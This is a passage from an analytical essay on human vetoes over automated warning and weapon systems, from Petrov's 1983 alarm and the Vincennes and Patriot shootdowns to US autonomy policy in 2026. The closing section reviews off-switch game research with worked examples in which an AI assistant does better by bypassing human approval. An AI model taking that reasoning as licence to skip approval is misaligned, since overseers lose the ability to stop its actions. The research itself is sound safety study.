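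Some Soviet testimony also supports Blair. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet weapons specialist, told an American interviewer that the country's basic posture was to strike first if war seemed certain. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, he said well-informed leaders did not believe their systems could survive an attack and respond effectively.

But Blair's most precise evidence comes from the 1990s. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told the US Congress that Russian procedures allowed three or four minutes to detect an attack and about as long for the leaders to decide. He also told PBS Frontline that Russia then relied on launch on warning more than ever, because it could no longer afford to keep many submarines at sea or mobile missiles in the field. By that reasoning, Soviet leaders in 1983 were under less pressure to launch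 quickly.

### Waiting for the first explosion

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers were promoting different strategies, and the government appointed a commission to settle the dispute. The commission recommended absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. Satellites could provide a second source of evidence, but leaders who wanted both sources to agree still had to wait for the radars.

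In Podvig's account, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the General Staff validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then would the leaders decide whether to fire, and they might have chosen not to answer a single explosion. No missiles were coming on 26 September 1983, so the General Staff would not have received that proof.

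Three levels of assessment also stood above Petrov's centre.

| Command post | What it could add to the satellite alarm |
|---|---|
| Serpukhov-15, under Petrov | The operators' view of the images, and his knowledge of the software |
| Early-warning army | Ground-radar data, but only after about 15 minutes |
| Air Defence Forces | Unknown |
| General Staff | Reports of nuclear explosions, and presumably intelligence on American forces |

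Podvig thinks these officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov's help. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew the system was unreliable. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the equipment worked. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack went out to every higher command centre as a real alarm. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer processed the path of an American missile, meant for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

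The 1978 case shows that the level directly above a warning site could catch a false alarm. But that alarm came from an unannounced demonstration, which a telephone call to the radar site could have cleared up. If Petrov had endorsed the alarm in 1983, a call to his site would have reached an officer who insisted that the attack was real.

Blair told Congress that no false alarm before 1995 had led to an emergency conference of Soviet or Russian leaders. The 1983 alarm therefore stopped somewhere below them. This is consistent with Podvig's view that the lower levels worked, but it is equally consistent with Blair's view, because Petrov had reported the alarm as false within minutes.

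### What the archives would have to contain

The two men disagree most about whether Soviet leaders would have launched before any warhead exploded. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed such a launch, so their dispute is over what the leaders would have chosen. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists launch on warning among the types of nuclear strike that the Cold War produced. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) adds that Moscow never explicitly stated a policy of retaliating only after an attack.

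Part of the dispute may be about words. Western writers often translate the Soviet planners' term "retaliatory-meeting strike" as launch on warning, but in the record of Surikov's interview it means launching under attack, after the first warheads have landed. The Soviet Union began moving towards this option in the early 1980s, so it matters which procedures were in force that September. In 2000 Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, called the launch-authority arrangements of the time "unclear".

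Interviews with other Soviet officers do not settle the matter. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked on strategy at the General Staff, told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*) that by 1981 his colleagues had concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. He also remembered Leonid Brezhnev trembling when an exercise required him to make a decision about them. Brezhnev might well have hesitated over a satellite report, but he had died the year before Petrov's alarm. The interviewers also warned that they had written some of the summaries from memory and that many of their subjects were uncomfortable.

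Several kinds of document would help more than further interviews:

- The duty instructions for Serpukhov-15 would show whether Petrov had the right to dispute the computer.
- The launch procedures in force in September 1983 would show whether leaders had to wait for explosions.
- Logs from the early-warning army and the General Staff would show what those officers checked, and whether any of them doubted the alarm before Petrov called.
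- Records of leadership exercises would show how leaders reacted to a warning when nothing had yet exploded.

A high-level commission investigated the alarm, and its report to the defence minister might answer some of these questions. But Podvig describes the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. Nearly everything known about them comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

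Podvig has the better case on the available evidence, because he describes the procedure in more detail and for the right period. A Soviet launch would have been unlikely even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The leaders would more plausibly have issued the preliminary command, since Podvig thinks the threshold for this was not prohibitively high. That would have brought Soviet forces a step closer to launching during a very tense autumn. Petrov may have prevented that step, which was worth doing, though it was a much smaller achievement than saving the world.

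Podvig's reassurance about 1983 may not apply today, because since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed for using nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it, without mentioning explosions.

### What another layer adds

If the early-warning army would have rejected the alarm anyway, Petrov's refusal was hollow that night under the counterfactual test. This seems unfair to him and shows a limit of applying the test to one person at a time. When two officers would each have caught the same error, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both could be disastrous. A better measure is how many errors the whole chain would let through, and how many more would pass without a particular officer.

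The answer depends on whether the officers' errors are independent. Suppose each of three officers lets through one false alarm in ten. If their errors are independent, one false alarm in a thousand gets past all three. If the second and third officers repeat the first's judgment, one in ten gets through, as it would without them.

Repeated approvals can even do harm by making the warning look better supported. If Petrov had endorsed the alarm, an officer above him might have counted the computer and Petrov as two sources, although both relied on the same satellites. Rear Admiral Less was in a similar position when he approved the Vincennes's request to fire, because he had only the ship's own report. Senior officers may also have less evidence than their subordinates. The satellite images were at Serpukhov-15, and Petrov's superiors could use them, and his knowledge of the software, only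 through what he told them.

On 9 November 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake made an American computer display a massive Soviet attack, and missile crews prepared to launch. Forden and colleagues explain that American leaders discovered the error when they looked at the raw data from their early-warning satellites, which showed no launches. This was a good extra check because the satellite data was independent of the computer display that the tape had corrupted.

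The Soviet Union apparently improved its warning evidence after Petrov's alarm. The following year it began dedicating a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watching the American missile fields from a very different angle, where the same reflections would not reach it. Better evidence could help every officer in the chain without adding another officer.

More review also takes time and makes it more likely that a warning of a real attack will be stopped. If each of the three reviewers independently dismisses one real attack in twenty, and any of them can stop the warning, together they will stop about one in seven warnings of real attacks. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions, as Podvig describes it, was an unusually strong check because it did not depend on the satellites, the software or anyone's opinion of them, but it required the country to accept being hit first.

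### The refusals that nobody hears about

Petrov became famous because he refused and was right. Famous cases are a very biased sample, so his story doesn't show that people are good at overruling faulty warning systems.

Nuclear warnings are an extreme example because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the Soviet Union or the United States, so every officer who dismissed a warning of one was right. An officer who would have dismissed any warning, like Berit at the coastal battery, would have the same perfect record as one with excellent judgment, because there was no real attack to miss. The record also contains no false alarm that led to nuclear war, since few people would have survived to record one.

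Correct dismissals of false alarms also go unnoticed when they are routine, and hardly anyone knows the names of the officers who made them. Blair writes that American officers held serious conferences about possible missile launches about once or twice a week, and normally resolved them at that level. Only a handful led to the next stage, a "threat assessment conference". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that one Cold War alarm led to a night-time telephone call to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, but not to the president.

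Outside nuclear warning, failures to act sometimes turn out badly, but they rarely make good stories. The Soviet air defence officers who lost their jobs over the Kuril flights had let American aircraft pass, which their superiors considered a serious mistake. Their reasons for holding back may have been as sensible as Petrov's.

Judging how well people overrule warning systems requires a record of every alarm, including those that officers endorsed and those they quietly dismissed. A small part of such a record exists from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that the order reached about thirty command centres and that only one obeyed, while the rest recognised it as a mistake. This gives some reason to doubt Petrov's belief that all of his colleagues would have confirmed the attack, although ignoring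 an order to raise readiness is less risky than dismissing a report of incoming missiles.

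## The cost of refusing wrongly and who takes the blame

Petrov rejected a warning and nobody died, because no missiles were coming. On 17 May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark held their fire as an Iraqi warplane approached in the Persian Gulf. The plane hit the ship with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors.

An AWACS had told the crew that the aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage fighter. But Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and the United States regarded Iraq as more or less friendly. By the time the crew challenged the pilot by radio, he had probably already fired. The ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, was on standby. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake.

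The Stark's weapons would not fire until somebody acted, so the crew's inaction had the same effect as a refusal, even though nobody aboard had weighed the evidence and decided not to fire on the aircraft.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement had already allowed the USS Stark to defend itself before being hit. It blamed the captain, Glenn Brindel, and his watch officers for not recognising the threat and preparing for it. The Navy considered courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, but reprimanded them instead. Brindel retired early and Moncrief resigned.

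### What the Stark meant for Rogers

Although Sharp thought the existing rules were sufficient, the Navy's commanders in the Gulf received revised ones. Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report on Flight 655 that under these rules captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people".

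In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice warning aircraft over the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves by radio. Those that didn't answer, or that flew in a threatening way, might be at risk. Crowe complained that few airlines changed their routes.

Rogers would have known that another captain had lost 37 men and his career in the same waters by doing too little. How much this affected him on 3 July 1988 is a matter of inference, but Crowe mentioned the Stark as part of the background against which he thought people should judge Rogers. The revised rules also made it harder to justify waiting. If Rogers had held fire again and the aircraft had been an F-14 with a missile, he could not have claimed that he lacked permission to shoot.

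The Stark was a poor guide to the problem Rogers faced, though. Brindel's crew had identified the aircraft correctly but misjudged what its pilot would do, whereas Rogers did not know what kind of aircraft was approaching. Firing earlier protects a ship from a known warplane with uncertain intentions, but it leaves less time to find out whether an unidentified aircraft is a warplane. The radio notice should have helped, since an airliner could answer, but in practice it gave crews another reason to treat silence as hostile, even when the pilot was busy or the ship was calling on a channel airliners did not use.

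### Reprimands, medals and a missing log

| Person | What they did | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Brindel, captain of the Stark | Did not fire at a real attacker | Reprimand |
| Rogers, captain of the Vincennes | Fired at an airliner | Cleared, later decorated |
| Rogers's air-warfare adviser | Passed on a false report | Letter of censure, withdrawn |
| Patriot crew, Tornado | Fired at a friendly aircraft | No charges or discipline |
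| Patriot tactical director, F/A-18 | Gave the order that led to the launch | Board recommended a reprimand |
| Petrov | Rejected a false alarm | Reprimand over his log, by his own account |

When the Pentagon released Fogarty's findings, Crowe told reporters that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigation's main recommendation was to discipline nobody in the Navy. Rogers kept his command until the following May and later received the Legion of Merit for his time as captain.

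General Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, whom the newspaper identifies as Lieutenant Commander Lustig, for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. The letter was "non-punitive", meaning that it was private and stayed out of his record. Crowe thought that the adviser was not to blame and that the letter could not serve its purpose after so much publicity. Secretary Carlucci had it withdrawn, and the Navy later gave Lustig a commendation medal.

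I think Crowe was right about the publicity, but withdrawing Crist's letter removed the only penalty in these cases aimed squarely at a failure to check. Crowe was also right that nobody can double-check every report in battle, but this one was about to influence whether the captain fired, and the correct altitude was on the console in front of the adviser.

The Army board that examined the F/A-18 shootdown wanted the tactical director given a reprimand signed by a general. Such a reprimand can end an officer's career if it goes into the permanent file. Hawley considered this unwarranted, partly because he thought the crews in both Patriot shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

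Petrov's superiors did not reward him for being right. He later said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system, who included influential scientists. He left the army the year after the false alarm. His honours came decades later and mostly from abroad.

### What the next operator might conclude

A naval officer comparing Brindel with Rogers in late 1988 could easily have decided that it was safer to fire when in doubt. The official reasons for treating them differently were more sensible. Brindel's ship was unprepared for an attack it had permission to resist, while Rogers acted on false reports from people he had reason to trust. But an officer with a minute to decide is more likely to remember what happened to the two captains than the reasoning in the endorsements.

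An early-warning officer who heard about Petrov might draw a similar conclusion. If Petrov had followed the protocol and endorsed the alarm, he could have blamed the computer for any error. By rejecting it he took personal responsibility, and investigators criticised him even though he was right.

The proposed Patriot reprimand pushes in the other direction, but the next tactical director can do little with the advice to abort within ten seconds. He might learn to ask what mode the batteries are in before giving an order, which would be useful, or he might become reluctant to give orders during a missile attack. Firing by mistake also looks riskier for a naval career now than in 1988, because investigators faulted the USS Gettysburg captain's decision.

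Punishing bad outcomes can reward bad judgment. If the commander at the coastal battery holds an inquiry only when an enemy drone gets through, Arne, who approves every recommendation, never faces one, although he shoots down all four rescue helicopters. If the commander investigates only lost helicopters, Berit, who refuses every recommendation, never faces an inquiry, although she lets all sixteen drones through. Dora, who telephones the coastguard, misses one drone and loses one helicopter, so she faces an inquiry under either policy. A commander who wants more officers like Dora should check whether officers telephoned the coastguard when they had time, including on nights when nothing went wrong.

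### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame for such accidents often falls on the nearest person, who had only limited control over what the system did. She compares this operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

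One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early explanations focused on the operators' mistakes, although the panel's designers had given them a misleading indication.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown fits Elish's description best. His order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, and he had less than ten seconds to undo its result. Other people had chosen the mode, placed the batteries along one road and failed to tell crews about the false tracks. Hawley makes much the same point when he calls such mistakes "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's phrase for failures that a complex system will sooner or later produce, whoever is operating it.

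Most of the other cases fit the theory less well. Nobody punished the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, though they had even less information than the director. The Vincennes findings protected the reputation of Aegis by attributing the errors to the crew, but that attribution was accurate, because the system's data were right. The adviser also had real control over what he told Rogers. Petrov's case is closer to the theory. By his own account, his superiors were more comfortable criticising his log than the system his colleagues had built, although he had stopped the error from spreading.

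Elish's idea is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction. Armed forces have reasons to protect operators as well as equipment, because soldiers who expect punishment for honest mistakes may hesitate when they need to shoot. Blame can also disappear, as it largely did after the Tornado shootdown, and the families of the dead then learn that several factors contributed and no particular person was responsible.

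### When a human check excuses a bad system

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green focuses more on what happens before an accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong and overruling it only then.

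Green argues that an ineffective human check is worse than useless because it can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. It then has less reason to fix the algorithm or ask whether to use one at all, and it can blame that person if something goes wrong. He proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm an agency would have to justify using one for the task and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

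Green wrote mainly about civilian uses, such as software that advises judges on pretrial release. But his argument fits Patriot closely, because the Army relied on operators to catch the system's classification errors without testing whether they could. If the Army had needed to demonstrate that they could first, it would have had to show crews false tracks and count how many they rejected.

Green's remedy is harder to apply to weapons. A government cannot publish how its air defences classify aircraft without helping enemy aircraft pass as friendly. It may also need a weapon before the evidence is ready. The battery that shot down the Tornado, for example, deployed without its communications equipment because Iraqi missiles threatened the troops. Independent testers with access to classified information could take on part of the role that Green gives to the public.

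People sometimes catch a machine's errors. The Patriot officers south of Karbala examined the flight data and held fire, and Petrov rejected the satellite warning. Green objects to assuming that a check works without measuring how often it does, so he can accept these examples.

### The case for holding someone responsible

Some people worry more that automation will leave nobody responsible. If the crew can blame the computer, the designers can blame the crew, and commanders can blame both, none of them has much reason to prevent the next accident. A rule that makes a particular officer answer for each shot gives that officer a reason to demand better training or a working data link beforehand.

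In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that allied countries' policies on AI targeting differ in wording but rest on the same body of law.

The doctrine of command responsibility is of limited use in accidental shootdowns. Under it, commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. An honest misidentification is not usually a war crime, so in practice any consequences come through military discipline.

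Holding operators accountable also does not reliably make them more careful. It made no significant difference in the flight-simulator study of professional pilots. Holding people accountable is most useful when they had the time and authority to change something. The adviser on the Vincennes could have looked at his console. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no way to get a data link, but the officers who put them on duty without one could have given them stricter rules for firing until it arrived.

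### Positive human control

By 2017, when Hawley wrote about it, American law had required something like "positive human control" of automated air and missile defences for roughly 20 years. In his experience, this undefined requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems, because having a person at the console was enough to satisfy it.

Hawley's own interpretation is much more demanding. He connects the phrase with the "intelligent wariness" of organisations such as nuclear submarine crews and air traffic control centres, which operate for long periods in dangerous conditions with few accidents. Their people look for small errors before they grow into large ones. He did not think Patriot units met this standard in 2003 or 2017.

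The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process, but imposed no major new limits. Weapons that need senior approval go through two reviews, which the deputy secretary can waive for an urgent military need.

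The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* ("Autonomy in weapon systems") mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides. The American government had defended the wording at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, arguing that no single level suits every situation. This is fair, since a salvo of ballistic missiles leaves less room for human judgment than a lone aircraft does. However, the directive sets no minimum level, which it could do while still letting the level vary by situation.

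### An informed operator or a present one

Beyond a person at the console, the directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and training in the system's capabilities and limits. If the Army had met these requirements in 2003, the tactical director might have known that ready launchers would fire at once.

In another respect the directive is less demanding, because it does not require a person to approve each shot. It covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, and it exempts some supervised ones from senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. The exemption probably covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in automatic mode. In that mode the operator is not "in the loop" in the usual sense, although the official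 who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive thus requires operators to understand the weapon, but not to have independent evidence about the target. A well-trained crew with a clear display could comply while knowing as little about an approaching aircraft as the soldiers who shot down the Tornado. The requirement for judgment also applies mainly to the weapon's design. A weapon can meet it by letting operators use their judgment, even if they approve everything the computer recommends.

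The directive would not cover Petrov's situation, because it applies only to weapon systems. A false warning could therefore influence a decision to launch even though the warning system did not have to meet the directive's standards.

### The rewrite of 2026

The Pentagon did not revise Directive 3000.09 in 2025, but the directive's future became uncertain in 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The requirement was still in the directive that summer (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

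On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The Patriot crews nominally had that ability. The memorandum's clause holding commanders accountable concerns civil liberties, privacy and free speech, and does not mention mistaken attacks.

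Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgment. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Changing the policy could therefore remove the need for an operator's approval without changing the weapon, much as switching Patriot to automatic mode does.

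The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's more detailed version would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which goes further than requiring it to design weapons that allow such judgment. The Senate version would also require that operators have adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Liang thought the proposal's chances of passing the full Congress were uncertain.

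The Senate draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could preserve some of the cases, seldom made public, in which an operator stopped a wrong attack. Such a repository might also have alerted other Patriot crews to the false tracks in Kuwait and Jordan before the invasion. But "adequate monitoring data" could still mean only data from the weapon itself. The crew that shot down the Tornado had plenty of that data, but needed someone who knew that two British jets were returning.

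## Calculating what a veto is worth

Someone who knew that two Tornados were due back could have helped the Patriot crew only because the computer was sometimes wrong. Its error rate depends on what one counts.

Patriot units wrongly shot down two aircraft in the 41,000 coalition sorties that the Defense Science Board reported, or one for every 20,500 sorties.

A crew deciding whether to fire needs a different figure, the share of engagements that were wrong. By then the computer has already reported a threat, so the thousands of aircraft it never mistook for missiles are irrelevant. Patriot units engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were wrong. Both figures are correct, but a crew that had heard only the first would trust a warning far too much.

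The share of warnings that are real is

m·d / (m·d + n·f)

where m is the number of missiles, d the fraction of them that the computer detects, n the number of friendly flights and f the fraction of those that it mislabels. Because m was so small in Iraq, a slightly higher f would have made most warnings false. Suppose the computer had detected all nine missiles but mislabelled one flight in a thousand. It would have been right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights and still produced 41 false warnings, so only 9 warnings in 50 would have been real.

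The figure of 18 per cent also obscures a difference between the two labels. Nine of the ten objects that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were real, but the only object known to have been engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The figure also excludes false warnings that crews ignored. Riggs's sources described fifteen on Echo Battery's screen the day after the F/A-18 shootdown, and one that the battery farther south rejected. If only these sixteen are added, 18 of 27 warnings were false.

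### The threshold for firing

Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Let M be the harm that follows if the crew hold fire against a real threat, and F the harm if they shoot at something harmless. Holding fire costs p·M on average, and firing costs (1 − p)·F. Firing is better when p·M is larger than (1 − p)·F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The table counts harm in deaths.

| Deaths from a wrong shot (F) | Deaths from a missed threat (M) | Fire if p is above |
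|---|---|---|
| 2, the crew of a Tornado | 2 | 50% |
| 2, the crew of a Tornado | 20 soldiers | 9% |
| 290, the people on Flight 655 | 37, as on the Stark | 89% |

Deaths are a crude measure. Losing a Patriot radar exposes the troops behind it to later missiles, and a captain has a special duty to his own crew. If Rogers had counted each sailor's death as equal to ten passengers' deaths, the threshold in the last row would have fallen to 44 per cent. M should also be smaller if the interceptor is likely to miss, because firing then prevents less harm.

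Nobody in the control stations had either estimate of the share of warnings that were real. If it was 82 per cent, as the eleven engagements suggest, a crew with no other information should have fired unless a wrong shot was more than four and a half times as bad as a missed missile. Agreeing with the computer could therefore be reasonable. But if two-thirds of warnings were false, as the larger count implies, the crew should have held fire unless a missed missile was at least twice as bad as a wrong shot.

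For a nuclear launch, F is enormous, and M is only what a country loses by waiting for better evidence. If its forces can still retaliate after the first explosions, M is small by comparison and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Blair worried that leaders who expected to lose their forces within minutes would think M was enormous too.

### An independent check and a copy

A hypothetical battery receives 110 warnings, 90 for real missiles and 20 for friendly aircraft, the same proportions as in the eleven engagements. If a wrong shot and a missed missile are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50 per cent. If the crew have only the warning to go on, they should fire every time, and they will make 20 mistakes.

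Now suppose the crew can also telephone an air traffic centre that correctly identifies nine in ten missiles and nine in ten aircraft, and whose errors are independent of the computer's. The centre correctly identifies 18 of the 20 aircraft and mistakes 9 of the 90 missiles for aircraft. When the crew hear "aircraft", the chance of a real missile is therefore 9 in 27, or 33 per cent, and they should hold fire. When they hear "missile", the chance is 81 in 83, or 98 per cent, and they should fire. They then shoot down two aircraft and let nine missiles through, making 11 mistakes instead of 20.

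If the telephone is replaced with a second console that runs the same software on the same radar data, the console displays "missile" all 110 times. Because 90 of them are real missiles, the probability stays at 82 per cent and the crew still make 20 mistakes. The table includes an intermediate check that copies the computer half the time and otherwise works like the air traffic centre.

| Check | Aircraft shot down | Missiles missed | Mistakes |
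|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent, 90% accurate | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Copies the computer half the time | 11 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Copies the computer every time | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A copy does harm if the crew mistake it for an independent check. They will then put the probability of a missile at 98 per cent when it is still 82. Suppose a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed missile, so the crew should fire only above 90 per cent. Without the second console, they would hold fire and miss 90 missiles. With it, they would fire at everything and shoot down 20 aircraft, which is as bad as missing 180 missiles. The second battery's report on the night of Nathan White's death may have had this effect, because interference could mislead both radars.

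People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, also run checks that cannot expose the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people doing this work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its plan may well contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

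An independent check can also be worthless. If a missed missile is three times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing falls to 25 per cent. If the centre answers "aircraft", there is still a 33 per cent chance of a missile, so the crew should fire whatever the centre tells them. A centre that was right 99 times in 100 would be worth calling, because the chance of a missile after it answered "aircraft" would be only 4 per cent.

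The call also takes time. In the original example, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the call prevents nine mistakes. If more than nine of the 81 missiles that the centre correctly identifies get through during the call, the crew would have done better to fire at once.

### The off-switch game

In the battery example, a person decides whether to seek advice before acting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put a machine in that position. Their robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot has three options:

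- It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, and the human gets U.
- It can switch itself off, and the human gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know U. The human does. If she chooses sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. A robot that does not wait must choose on the basis of the average value of U, which mathematicians write as E[U]. Waiting is at least as good:

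E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever value U takes, max(U, 0) is at least 0 and at least U, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of U.

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The gain of 8 is the average loss she avoids by refusing bad bookings.

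Suppose Rob is more confident, and the range is −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob still has a slight reason to ask.

The gain disappears if Alice's answer has nothing to do with the hotel. If she tosses a coin in the first example, waiting is worth half of 10, so Rob should book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which may switch a robot off, but a strike is no evidence that the robot's plan was bad.

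Often the human has some evidence about U without knowing it exactly. Waiting is then worth E[max(E[U | I], 0)], where I is her evidence and E[U | I] is the average value of the action given that evidence. Waiting gains nothing if the evidence is unrelated to U, because this average then never changes. It also gains nothing if the evidence is relevant but never strong enough to change the decision. In the second example, if Alice knew only whether the hotel was in the better or worse half of the range, she would approve either way, because even the worse half is worth 15 on average. The air traffic centre became useless for the same reason when missed missiles were three times as bad.

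Neth connects the inequality to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Free information never makes a decision worse on average for someone who maximises expected value and is certain to update correctly on what they learn. But an AI with a different decision rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, could reasonably prefer not to ask. An AI might also misunderstand the answer.

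If Rob sometimes hears yes as no and no as yes, asking is still better than booking without asking as long as he mishears fewer than about 31 per cent of the answers in the first hotel example, or 1.2 per cent in the second. A confident machine therefore has a reason to bypass a human who makes even occasional mistakes, and sometimes it would be right to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

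A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from her imperfect choices. The robot has no reason to leave its off switch working unless it is uncertain about those preferences. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would be bad at choosing useful actions.

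### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the AI different information. Even though it assumes that both have the same goal and that the human is perfectly rational, the AI sometimes does best by bypassing the off switch.

In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has either legacy code for the job, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

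| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, nothing is deleted | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. The human does not know which code the assistant has, so she refuses on version 1.0, where agreeing would average −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would average +2. The overall average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

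They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code does little harm on the wrong system, so running it is worth +1 on average. When the assistant waits, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The overall average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest of any plan. Under this plan, the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has the same goal as the human.

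If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. This follows from the paper's general result that a side with all the relevant information the other has can decide alone without any loss. The AI can therefore always wait safely for a fully informed human, while a human's approval adds nothing if the AI already knows everything she does.

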